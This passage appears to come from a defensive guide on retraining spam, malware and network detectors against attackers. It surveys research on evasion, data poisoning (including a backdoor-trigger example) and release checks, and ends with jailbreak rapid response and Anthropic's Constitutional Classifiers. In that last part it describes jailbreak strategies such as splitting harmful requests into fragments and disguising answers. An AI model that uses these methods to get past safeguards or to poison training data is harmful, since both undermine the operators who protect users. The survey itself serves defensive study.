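| None | 100% | 13% | – | 0.24 hours |
| Pixel changes to old and new samples | 2–5% | no consistent improvement | up to 8 points | 0.9 hours |
| MalGuise on new malware only | 100% | 5% | up to 4 points | 0.76 hours |
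| MalGuise on old and new malware | 100% | 3% | 32–44 points | 18.4 hours |

Each kind of training worked only against the attack it simulated, and a stronger version of the same attack could still defeat it. When the attacker made pixel changes four times as large as those in training, the attack's success rate rose to about 70 per cent at a threshold that allowed 2 per cent false positives. Training on the larger changes reduced that rate to 9 per cent, but that model also missed more ordinary malware.

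Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector already detected. This left between 54 and 541 samples, depending on the month and threshold. The restriction makes the comparison fair, but these samples were the easiest to detect, so the attacks' success rates on typical malware could well be higher.

Adversarial training is a proactive defence, so it can begin before release, but it protects only against attacks the defender thought to simulate. Retraining on observed attacks is reactive, so analysts can confirm that the attacks are real, but some have already succeeded by then. Frequent retraining may still disrupt an attack tuned to last month's model. In these tests, however, the attacker always worked against the current model, and the monthly update did not protect against the pixel attack.

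Operators can also combine the two approaches. If analysts recover an evasion tool such as MalGuise from a real incident, the operator can run it on the latest month's malware and add the results to the next training set. The operator then has many examples of the new evasion method without waiting for attackers to supply them. In Li and colleagues' tests, generating these samples took about half an hour a month on 30 parallel processes.

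## Adding new features

Retraining can only improve how the model uses the features it already has. If an attack matches a legitimate input on all of them, the operator has to add a new feature that distinguishes the two.

### Why no boundary can help

Suppose a spam filter uses two features: the number of suspicious words in the text and the number of attachments. A spammer puts the whole message into an attached picture, so the email's values are (0, 1). An email from a relative with a holiday photograph attached has the same values, so the filter must treat both emails the same way. If 100 such emails arrive and 30 are spam, passing them all makes 30 mistakes and flagging them all makes 70. Retraining can give the filter an accurate estimate that 30 per cent of these emails are spam, but it can't help the filter identify which ones are.

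A third feature, the number of words in attached pictures, solves the problem. The spam might now have the values (0, 1, 40) and the photograph (0, 1, 0), so a rule that flags more than ten words in a picture separates them.

Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, divide the damage from evasion into a part that better features must repair and a part that retraining can repair:

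increase in error = (best possible error under attack − best possible error before) + (current error under attack − best possible error under attack)

"Best possible" means the lowest error that any classifier could achieve with the same features. They call the first bracket feature vulnerability and the second learning vulnerability. Suppose the filter made no mistakes on 100 emails, 30 of them spam, until spammers moved their text into pictures. Now all 30 get through. If 20 of them have nine attachments each, which no legitimate email has, retraining can catch those. The other 10 look like legitimate emails containing photographs, so retraining on the same features can't catch them. Learning vulnerability is then 20 percentage points and feature vulnerability is 10.

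Maiorca and colleagues tested this on a detector of malicious Flash files, a format once common for web animations. The detector used 50 features, such as how many images a file contained and how often it called certain built-in functions. The simulated attacker only added content, because removing content might have broken the malware. After 100 additions, every attack got past the support vector machines, even at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Adding 3,000 attack samples to the training data helped very little.

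New attacks on the retrained model moved the malware closer to harmless files. A rough measure of feature vulnerability rose from 0.076 to 0.131, still far from the maximum of 0.5, which would mean complete overlap. The calculation assumes that the feature values follow bell curves, so it is better evidence of the direction of movement than of its size. Retraining on simulated attacks still helped against ordinary new malware, raising the share of 2016 samples that one model caught from 69.5 to 85.1 per cent.

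### The history of image spam

Spammers first evaded word-based filters by misspelling words, inserting formatting code into them and adding words typical of ordinary mail. Features that counted exact words missed the altered words, so designers added features that detected the alterations, such as symbols in the middle of a word.

Around 2005, spammers began putting their whole message in an attached picture. The text left in the email was often random or harmless, so the filter's text features measured nothing relevant. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, found pictures in 4 per cent of the spam they received between October 2004 and August 2005, and in 25 per cent between April and August 2006.

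Besides blocking known pictures by their hashes, defenders began to use optical character recognition (OCR), which converts a picture of text into text. Fumera and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of emails and then gave it the words that OCR found in pictures. With the threshold set for at most 1 per cent false positives, the classifier missed 36.9 per cent of image spam using only the email's own text, 25.3 per cent using both texts and 19.0 per cent using only the picture's text. Replacing the OCR output with text typed by hand made almost no difference, so OCR errors were not yet a problem.

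None of the legitimate emails in this test had pictures, so the results do not show how often the filter would block legitimate emails with text in their pictures. Ignoring the email's own text would also be risky, because a spammer could attach a picture of harmless text to an ordinary spam message. Fumera and colleagues suggest scoring the email's text and the picture's text separately and using the higher score, which would prevent this.

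They also predicted that spammers would start to distort the text in pictures, as websites do in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated users. Spammers soon did so. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2011) report in *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* that spammers obscured the text so that OCR could not recognise its letters, as well as making the random changes that defeated hashes.

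Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how obscuring the text in spam images affects SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that adds up the scores of many rules and flags an email if the total exceeds 5. Its OCR rule adds 3 points when it finds a known spam word. The researchers obscured artificial spam images in three ways, keeping the text readable to people. When the obscuring was at full strength, the OCR rule caught none of the images with randomly coloured text and backgrounds or with lines cutting through the letters, but it caught about 66 per cent of those with uneven letters on a background of random shapes.

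The whole filter was much harder to evade. In the best configuration, its other rules still caught 75 to 90 per cent of the emails when the OCR rule failed, because noise in a picture does not change the rest of the email. On real image spam, the filter caught over 80 per cent without OCR and only 6 percentage points more with it. These tests contained no legitimate email, so they do not measure false positive rates.

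The noise itself then became a feature, since legitimate senders rarely have a reason to hide text from software. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007), in *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection*, proposed looking for signs of obscured text instead of trying to read it. Their *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information* (2007) describes two such features, one for broken or merged letters and one for noise around the letters, which they had tested only on a personal collection of spam images. However, spammers who remove the noise to avoid detection make their text readable to OCR again. Biggio and Roli report that image spam later declined, while spammers kept inventing other tricks.

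### Grouping related program calls

Malware authors also replace one detail with another that does the same job. XLoader, a spying program for Android phones, first sent stolen data to its server through an ordinary web request. Later versions used a direct network connection and then an encrypted one. Each method uses a different API call, a request to a function that Android provides. A detector with one feature per call therefore represents the three methods by separate features, with nothing to indicate that they do the same thing.

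Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing State-of-the-art Classifiers with API Semantics to Detect Evolved Android Malware*, built APIGraph to group such calls. The collection of apps of the same name, used in the retraining studies, comes from this work. APIGraph has three steps:

1. Software reads Android's official documentation and records how calls, classes and permissions are related. For example, all three of XLoader's methods need permission to use the internet.
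2. It gives each item and each type of relation a list of numbers, chosen so that adding a relation's numbers to one item's gives roughly those of the related item. Calls with similar relations therefore get similar numbers.
3. It sorts about 59,000 calls into 2,000 groups, which replace the individual calls as features.

Zhang and colleagues tested four existing detectors on 322,594 apps from 2012 to 2018, a tenth of them malicious. They trained each detector on one year and tested it on the next. In a separate test, they counted the labels needed to maintain a detector from 2013 to 2018. Whenever the detector's F1 fell below 0.8, they labelled the apps it was least certain about and retrained it until its F1 reached 0.9.

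| Detector | F1 over the next year (AUT), single calls | F1 over the next year (AUT), grouped calls | Labels needed, single calls | Labels needed, grouped calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MamaDroid | 0.63 | 0.75 | 22,411 | 14,999 |
| DroidEvolver | 0.73 | 0.88 | 20,767 | 12,913 |
| Drebin | 0.75 | 0.87 | 167,005 | 6,173 |
| Drebin-DL | 0.80 | 0.87 | 28,408 | 9,292 |

Grouping helped every detector, so the benefit does not depend on one learning algorithm. Drebin's 96 per cent reduction in labels is partly due to how many it needed without grouping, which was more than half the number of apps. The counts leave out the labels an operator would need to know that F1 had fallen below 0.8.

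The grouped features changed much less over time within malware families. This is weaker evidence, because broad groups overlap more than single calls do, and a feature present in every app would be stable but useless for detection. APIGraph also cannot group calls that an app hides, for instance by loading code only at runtime. *Slowing Down the Aging of Learning-based Malware Detectors with API Knowledge* (2022) extends the method to Windows, with five detectors and nearly 340,000 samples.

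### Measuring what a program does

Many malware detectors use static features, such as a file's size and byte patterns, which software can measure without running the program. An attacker can change these without changing what the program does. Trident, which Saul and colleagues presented in May 2026, adds features from sandbox reports of what the program did.

The conventional classifier in Trident's three-way vote is a set of decision trees that use static features. Gemini's behaviour rules vote "malicious" if more than six groups of similar rules match a program, "harmless" if none match, and "uncertain" otherwise. Saul and colleagues prepared the system on data from one month and tested it on the next twelve without retraining:

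| Detector | Malware caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, static features | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| The same trees, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Neurlux, a neural network using behaviour | 92.5% | 0.97% |
| Rules and Gemini, using behaviour | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The averages don't show how quickly the static features became outdated. By the last month, the decision trees missed 15 per cent of malware from families in their training data and 27 per cent from new families, compared with 3 and 17 per cent for the rules and Gemini. The decision trees gave one program from a new family a low score, but it matched several rules because it behaved like older malware.

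Behavioural features do not explain all the improvement, since Neurlux used them too and still became less accurate over time. Saul and colleagues suggest that Gemini's general knowledge kept it from relying on coincidences. In one older dataset, for example, the word "Spotify" appeared only in malware. An ordinary learning algorithm would treat the word as a warning sign, whereas a language model has learned that Spotify is a music service.

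The rules mostly missed programs with very short sandbox reports. Some of these programs had crashed, and malware can also detect a sandbox and stay inactive. Static features still work in these cases, so they complement the features taken from sandbox reports.

To check whether Gemini had benefited from already knowing the older malware, Saul and colleagues repeated part of the test on malware first seen in 2026. The new rules caught 93.9 per cent of it, almost the same as the 94.2 per cent that rules alone caught in the original test. They had no new harmless programs, so they could not measure false positives on current software.

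### Measuring feature stability

Minnei and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well features keep their meaning over time. For each feature, a statistical test determines whether higher values go with malware, with harmless programs, or reliably with neither. Software runs the test on the training data and again on the next batch, then calculates

β = (features that keep their association − features whose association changes) / all features

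A change occurs when a feature's association reverses, disappears or newly appears. If six of ten features keep their association, one feature's association reverses, another's disappears and the remaining two features never had one, β is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4, where the 2 counts the reversal and the loss.

Models with higher stability tended to have higher F1 scores (the linear correlation was 0.58 on Android apps and 0.72 on Windows programs), but models with similar stability could still differ in F1. The measure requires true labels for the new batch, so it is better for explaining a decline than for detecting one early. It can show an operator which features have stopped working, but retraining can also raise β without any new features by updating the associations in the training data.

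### Choosing a feature

Ideally, an attacker cannot change a feature without spoiling the attack. Spammers have to keep their text readable, and phishing emails have to look professional, which limits how much noise they can contain. By contrast, Maiorca and colleagues found no Flash feature that was both necessary to malware and rare in harmless files, so adding content was enough to disguise an attack.

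The features that are hardest to change are often slow to compute. A sandbox can take five minutes or more per program. At that rate, checking all of the invented filter's million daily items would take about 3,500 sandboxes running around the clock, while checking only the most suspicious 1 per cent would take about 35. Fumera and colleagues likewise suggest using OCR only when faster checks are inconclusive, and storing the extracted text in case the same picture arrives again. However, an attack that easily passes the faster checks never reaches the slower one.

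Some features take much longer to deploy than others. SpamAssassin's operators can add a rule, set its score by hand and leave the other scores unchanged, although Biggio and colleagues warn that the old scores may no longer be the best. For APIGraph, two security experts spent about three days writing the patterns that extract relations from the documentation, but the next version of Android needed no new patterns.

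A model can learn to use a new feature only from examples that include it, so the operator has to measure that feature in old data. This is impossible if the operator kept only the old feature values. Even with the original files, some measurements may be missing. Saul and colleagues ended up with usable sandbox reports for 87 per cent of the malware in their dataset but only 53 per cent of the harmless programs. They left out the rest; otherwise, a model might have learned to treat a missing report as a sign of a harmless program. An operator without enough old data can start with a hand-written rule and collect measurements for later retraining.

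### Features that a network learns

Neural networks have this problem too, even though they learn their own features from raw inputs such as pixels. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, using the iCub robot. A network trained beforehand turns each picture into 4,096 numbers, and a small classifier uses these to name the object. When a human teacher corrects the robot, only the classifier learns from the correction, because the robot lacks the computing power to retrain the whole network.

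If an altered picture of a cup produces the same 4,096 numbers as a picture of a sponge, the small classifier has to give both the same answer, just as the spam filter had to treat the two emails alike. Retraining the classifier can help with attacks whose numbers are far from those of all the training examples, but not with this one.

Biggio and Roli trace the problem to how the network turns pixels into features. Learning algorithms assume that similar inputs have similar features, but in a deep network a small change to the pixels can move a picture a long way in feature space, into the middle of another class. They conclude that the operator has to retrain or redesign the deeper layers, which compute the features, as well as the last ones.

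Retraining the deeper layers can work because the two pictures still have different pixels, even though their features match. The model may therefore learn a better feature without an engineer designing it. But retraining changes every feature, so the operator also has to refit any classifier that uses them and reset its threshold. An attacker can then search for a new alteration that fools the updated network.

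Learned features also cannot supply information missing from the input. For example, if a network receives only an email's text, its features cannot capture the words in an attached picture.

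## Preventing attackers from corrupting the retraining data

A filter learns about new attacks, and how to use new features, from recent traffic, some of which comes from attackers. Anyone who can send the filter an input or a report can therefore influence the next model. Honest reviewers also make labelling errors, but an attacker can make every bad example push the model in the same direction. Weekly retraining gives the attacker 52 chances a year to do this, and each can build on the one before.

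### Ways into the training data

Attackers usually cannot alter a company's existing training data, but they can often add to it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* mentions online malware collections and honeypots, which gather samples for training, including any that an attacker submits. Operators who use honeypots to discover new attacks therefore need to monitor the honeypots too.

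Attackers can also corrupt retraining data through user reports. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, think it is hard to trick honest people into marking spam as legitimate. But they point out that many users of web-based email may be malicious and mislabel messages on purpose. Pseudo-labels are even easier to exploit because the attacker does not have to fool a person.

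A predictable schedule helps an attacker time an attack. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, describes "frontrunning", in which an attacker inserts malicious content into a public source just before somebody collects a copy. It traces the term to guidance that agencies of allied governments issued in May 2025. An attacker who knows when a filter's weekly data collection closes could do the same, leaving analysts little time to correct the labels.

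*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, distinguishes attacks that raise a model's errors in general, attacks that target particular inputs, and backdoors. A backdoor is a pattern that the model learns to associate with a class the attacker chose. Suppose an attacker sends the three-word filter's users thousands of harmless emails that all contain the invented word "zorvex". Reviewers label them legitimate, and the next retraining gives "zorvex" a weight of −4. An email saying "cheap pills zorvex" now scores −0.5 and passes. Every label in the training set is correct, so rechecking the labels would not reveal the attack.

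The best-known case of a model learning from hostile users is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Microsoft designed it to learn language from conversations, and it learned offensive statements. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues count this as poisoning, along with similar failures of a Chinese and a Korean chatbot. The label fits any messages that changed how Tay later answered other people, but not cases where a chatbot merely repeats an offensive sentence to the person who typed it, because the model has learned nothing. Tay was also not a filter being retrained against attacks, so its failure is weak evidence of how well such filters resist poisoning. In a clearer example from the same survey, a group of extremists tried to corrupt Google's image search by submitting pictures of portable ovens on wheels under an antisemitic label.

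### Shifting a detector slowly

The effect of gradual poisoning is easiest to calculate for a very simple detector. The detector keeps the average of past inputs' features, accepts any input within a fixed distance (the radius) of that average, and flags everything else. Each accepted input moves the average slightly. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out the best way to attack this detector.

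The attacker wants the detector to accept an attack that lies four radii from the average. The detector learns only from inputs it accepts, so the attacker submits a harmless input at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack. If each new input has a weight of 1/1,000, the average moves by a thousandth of a radius. The accepted region moves with it, so the next input can lie a little further out. After 3,000 inputs the average has moved three radii, and the detector accepts the attack.

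A detector that starts with 1,000 points and keeps all its data, weighted equally, is harder to move because each new input counts for less than the one before. After i inputs the average has moved by at most

ln(1 + i/n)

radii, where n is the number of points at the start. Moving it three radii therefore takes 1,000 × (e³ − 1), or about 19,000 inputs. The difference between the two detectors depends heavily on the distance:

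| Distance the average has to move | Inputs needed, fixed weight of 1/1,000 | Inputs needed, all data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | 197 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,720 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,100 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,400 |

The detector that is harder to corrupt is also slower to follow legitimate changes. If legitimate traffic shifts to new values that are still within the radius, the detector with fixed weights completes 95 per cent of the adjustment after about 3,000 new inputs, while the one that keeps every point needs 19,000. An attacker needs almost exactly as many inputs in each case to move the average three radii. Raising the fixed weight to 1/100 cuts both the legitimate adjustment and the attack to about 300 inputs. The detector that keeps every point also gets slower as it accumulates points, and once it holds 20,000, a similar adjustment takes 380,000 new ones.

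Carefully choosing which old data to discard does not avoid the problem. Kloft and Laskov considered dropping the oldest point, a random point, or the point most similar to the new one, and the attacker's progress stayed proportional to the number of inputs. In their simulations with many features, dropping the most similar point made the detector easier to move than keeping the weights fixed.

### Limiting the attacker's share

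The calculation so far assumes that the attacker sends all the new inputs. Honest inputs pull the average back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the new data, the two forces balance when the average has moved

ν / (1 − ν)

radii. An attacker with 5 per cent of the data can move it by only 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts, and moving it three radii would take 75 per cent of the data. The weight of each input affects how quickly the average approaches this limit but leaves the limit itself unchanged. An operator who can keep the attacker's share small can therefore let the model adapt quickly, which makes a cap on each source more attractive than slow learning.

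Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. The attacks lay close to normal traffic, 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. An attacker would need to control between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic to get them accepted. For one attack, where the formula gave 15.2 per cent, a simulated attacker failed with 14 per cent and succeeded with 16. The first row of the table shows that keeping all the old data would hardly have helped at such short distances.

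The limit also depends on the detector continuing to accept honest inputs. If the average moves far enough, the detector starts to reject some of them, and they no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose switching off updates and reloading a safe earlier version whenever the false positive rate exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.5 per cent. With this rule, an attacker with 5 per cent of the data can move the average by at most 0.058 radii, barely more than before. To measure the false positive rate reliably, they suggest storing new data for perhaps 24 hours before the detector learns from them.

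They also keep the radius fixed. In the 2012 version of the paper, they warn that if the detector adjusted its own radius, attackers could poison that too, just as they could poison a self-adjusting threshold.

The risk of corruption depends on the attacker's share of the training set, which can be larger than their share of traffic. Attacks make up only 0.1 per cent of the invented filter's traffic, but balancing the classes raises their share of the training set. Active learning can raise it too, because it tends to select unusual items, which attackers can supply on purpose. If analysts label 560 items a week, an attacker needs to supply only 28 of them to account for 5 per cent of the new labels.

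These figures come from a detector far simpler than most in use, and a more complex model may behave differently. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied neural networks that detect attacks on industrial control systems and learn continually from new data. They succeeded in poisoning the detectors in some cases, but the detectors seemed more robust than those in other fields.

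### Poisoning a spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for example weekly, on all the email its staff receive. The attacker could write any text in the emails but could not choose their headers, and the attack emails always entered the training data labelled as spam. The attacker aimed to make the filter block so much legitimate email that people would switch it off.

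SpamBayes gives each word a score of

s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam that contains the word and h the share of legitimate email that does. It then adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen and combines the strongest ones into a score for the whole email. Suppose it has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and a supplier's name appears in ten of the legitimate ones and no spam. The name scores 0. If an attacker sends 101 spam emails containing it, the score jumps to 0.91. A common word that appears in 2,000 legitimate emails and 500 spam emails moves only from 0.20 to 0.23. Rare words are therefore the weak point, and most emails contain a few.

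The attacker does not need to know which rare words matter, because one email can contain a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When 1 per cent of a training set of 10,000 emails came from the attacker, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. When attack emails made up 2 per cent of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. Limiting the number of words from each sender would therefore have caught an attack that a limit on messages missed.

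A second attack targeted a single future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guessed some of the words the email would include and sent 300 spam messages containing those words to a filter trained on 5,000 emails. Guessing 30 per cent of the words was enough to change the filter's decision on 60 per cent of the 20 target emails.

Nelson and colleagues then tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how much harm each new email does before the filter learns from it:

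1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from a trusted collection.
2. Train one small filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this five times, and discard the new email if the average harm is too great.

Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values caught all the attack emails and discarded no others. However, RONI could not identify emails aimed at a single target. Those emails affect how a future message is classified, so the trusted collection may contain nothing that shows the damage. Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and the small training sets helped RONI, since one email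 among 21 has far more influence than one among 10,000.

They also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after each retraining, reasoning that poisoning raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. The filter stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it put almost all spam in its "unsure" category, even when attack emails were only 1 per cent of the training set. Users would still have had to sort that spam themselves.

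### Poisoning a network detector over several weeks

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied an attacker who manipulates a detector so that it will ignore a later flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim. The detector monitored Abilene, a US research network, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which normal traffic varies most. The detector flagged traffic that departed from these directions. Each week, the operator retrained it on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it had flagged.

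The attacker added extra traffic, called chaff, along the route of the planned flood. Adding most of it when the route was already busy made the traffic there vary more, so the detector came to treat large swings on that route as normal. Rubinstein and colleagues measured how often it then missed the flood:

| Attacker's preparation | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67% |
| One week, 10% extra traffic, attacker sees one link | 28% |
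| One week, 10% extra traffic, attacker sees the whole network and its future traffic | 38% |
| Three weeks, traffic on the route growing 5% a week | 50% |
| Three weeks, traffic on the route growing 15% a week | over 70% |

A 28 per cent chance of success may be enough for an attacker, who can try again. The team's earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), reported a 24 per cent chance and noted that having the detector learn more directions did not help.

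The slow attacks worked because each week's model accepted most of the chaff, which then corrupted the next week's model. At growth rates of up to 5 per cent a week, the detector rejected only about 5 per cent of the chaff. At 15 per cent it rejected more at first, but after a month it had learned to accept this chaff too. To reach a 50 per cent miss rate in a single week, an attacker would have needed to add about 18 per cent extra traffic. Removing flagged items before retraining, as many operators do, therefore gives weak protection against an attacker who adds chaff gradually.

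Rubinstein and colleagues simulated the traffic for attacks lasting several weeks because real traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work reliably. The simulated traffic had no long-term changes. In a real network, an operator would also have to tell chaff from ordinary growth, which would probably make a slow attack harder to notice.

Their defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces the standard deviation, which PCA uses to measure variation, with the median absolute deviation, which extreme values hardly affect. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the values from their median, multiplied by a constant. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median distance is 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 60, the standard deviation rises to 22.6, but the median distance stays at 1. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold from medians.

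Poisoning had little effect on the new detector, which performed about as well as the old one when there was no attack. But an attacker who controls more than half of the values can move the median anywhere, and on a quiet route that may not take much traffic.

### Checks before release

No single check stops both sudden and slow attacks, so an operator needs several. In the invented example, another 400 attacks get through for each day the checks add to the reaction time.

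1. Hold new data for a day or so before training on them, and vary the time at which collection closes. The delay gives users time to complain and analysts time to correct labels. It does not help against items that still look harmless afterwards, such as the "zorvex" emails.

2. Limit how much of the training set can come from one sender, account or network, counting words or bytes as well as items. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, an attacker would need 152 sources to reach the 15.2 per cent in Kloft and Laskov's hardest case. This takes almost no time, but it fails if new accounts are free, so the limit should apply to something that costs money or takes time to acquire, such as a paid subscription or an old domain. It can also slow learning when a genuine new attack comes from a single sender, because the model then gets few examples of it.

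3. Look for outliers, and use training methods that limit their influence. Inputs placed just inside the accepted region will get through, as in the slow attacks. The first examples of a new trick are often outliers too, so deleting them automatically could remove the very items that made retraining necessary. Sending them to an analyst avoids this but may take hours or days.

4. Measure the effect of new data on a trusted set, as RONI does. Testing each of a week's 560 labelled items would take 5,600 small training runs, which is practical for a simple filter but not for a large neural network. Testing all of one source's items together is cheaper, and may reveal harm that is too small to see in any one of them. RONI misses attacks on inputs unlike those in the trusted set. If that set is old, it may also reject honest data simply because legitimate traffic has changed.

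5. Run the new model on a fixed set of known attacks and legitimate items that never enters the training data. This takes minutes, and it would expose a dictionary attack at once, since the filter would block about a third of the legitimate items. It would miss a backdoor, because no item in the set contains the attacker's pattern. The operator should compare the results with those of a model from several months ago as well as the latest one. Otherwise, a rule that allows detection to fall by half a percentage point at each weekly release would allow a fall of 26 points in a year.

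6. Release the model to a small part of the traffic first. One per cent of the invented filter's traffic is 10,000 items a day. If the false positive rate rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent, false alarms among these items would rise from about 10 to 100, which the operator would soon notice from complaints. The same sample contains only about ten attacks, too few to tell whether the model has started to miss more of them. Meanwhile the old model handles the other 99 per cent of traffic and misses another 396 attacks a day.

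7. Keep earlier models, along with the date and source of every training item, so that a bad release can be undone. Going back to an old model takes minutes, but it also brings back the weaknesses that the new one had fixed. The operator has to remove the poisoned data as well, or the next retraining will learn from them again. After a slow attack, the last few models may all be corrupted, so the operator needs some that are months old. An attacker may also cause false alarms on purpose to make the operator go back to an old model or stop retraining.

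If holding the data, reviewing outliers and releasing in stages each take a day, the three-day delay lets through 1,200 more attacks for every new trick. Until the retrained model has passed its checks, the operator can stop some of these attacks with a lower threshold or a hand-written rule. A hand-written rule is not trained on the new data, so poisoned examples can affect it only if they mislead the person who writes it.

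## Applying the same steps to language model safeguards

The operator of a language model can use the same cycle of detecting attacks, checking decisions and retraining. Often the operator only has to change a separate classifier that screens users' prompts, the model's answers or both. Retraining a large language model is slow and expensive and may affect everything it does, but the operator can replace the classifier within days or weeks.

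A false negative here is a jailbreak that works, and a false positive is a harmless request that the system blocks. Because most requests are harmless, even a low false positive rate affects many people. At a million requests a day, a rate of 0.4 per cent would block about 4,000 harmless requests.

### The first test of rapid response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers stop looking for a perfect defence against jailbreaks and instead learn to block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples. They tested the idea on six known strategies:

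- having another model reword a request until it gets through
- hiding the request inside an innocent-looking task
- telling the model to change its own rules
- filling the prompt with examples of a model misbehaving
- leading a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject
- writing the request in code

For each strategy they also prepared a variant that the defender never saw, such as a different code.

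The targets were GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama Guard 2, a small language model, checked each prompt before the target model answered it. The defender saw as few as one successful jailbreak per attack strategy. Another language model summarised how that example worked and wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful goals. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation, and it resembles running a captured evasion tool on the latest malware.

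They compared five ways of using the imitations:

- writing text-matching rules that catch them
- fine-tuning the guard, which means training it further, on the imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts
- fitting a logistic regression, the method in Goodman and Yih's spam filter, to a numerical summary of each prompt
- showing the guard the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt
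- adding a short text to the prompt that reminds the main model of its principles

Fine-tuning the guard worked best. After one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks by a factor of more than 240 when they used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 when they used the unseen variants. Text-matching rules also cut the success rate by a factor of more than 15 on the same strategies but did much worse on the variants, just as hashes of known pictures had failed against slightly altered image spam.

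When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the guard on the observed examples alone, 12 per cent of all attacks still succeeded. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, about 1.3 per cent succeeded. The attack success rate was about 40 per cent lower when the strongest model wrote the imitations than when the weakest did.

Proliferation could also magnify poisoning, though they did not test this. If an attacker gets one misleading example into the set of observed jailbreaks, the defender may turn it into 1,000 training examples. An operator should therefore check each observed jailbreak before multiplying it.

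All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts, though fine-tuning the guard increased refusals only minimally. Peng and colleagues had reset the guard's threshold after training to keep its refusal rate the same. The harmless prompts used for both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may have partly adapted to it. WildChat's compilers had also filtered out inappropriate content, so the test probably contained few difficult cases, such as a nurse asking about overdoses.

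Peng and colleagues assumed that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, perhaps through a review too slow to run during the conversation. In the tests, they used a large language model's judgements as the ground truth. The results therefore show how well a defender can respond to jailbreaks it knows about, but not how many it would find. The attackers also did not know about the defence, and Peng and colleagues warn that those who do may find attacks that exploit it.

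### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published results for two generations of such guards. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. Software generates training examples from these rules, so the company can cover a new kind of misuse by rewriting the rules and generating new examples, instead of collecting and labelling real conversations.

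The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also increased computation by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the system, and they found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a field.

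*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks found in later testing and Anthropic's response. Some attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scattered them across a long prompt and had the model reassemble them. Others made the model disguise its answer, for instance by replacing sensitive words with innocent ones, so that nobody could recognise the answer as harmful without also reading the question.

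Retraining a classifier that reads only answers could not have stopped the disguised answers, so Cunningham and colleagues used an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question.

This version took 50 per cent more compute to run than the first generation, so the next version put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it. That classifier screened all traffic and passed on about 10 per cent for a closer check. Its false positives did little harm because they led to a second check rather than a refusal.

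In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. It works like the logistic regression in the online spam filter, but it weighs the main model's internal activations instead of words. These activations are numbers the model already computes while writing its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. The score is averaged over neighbouring words because a single word can cause a misleading spike. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores to decide.

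Cunningham and colleagues measured how hard each version was to break by having people try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Version | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious breaches | Share of real traffic refused |
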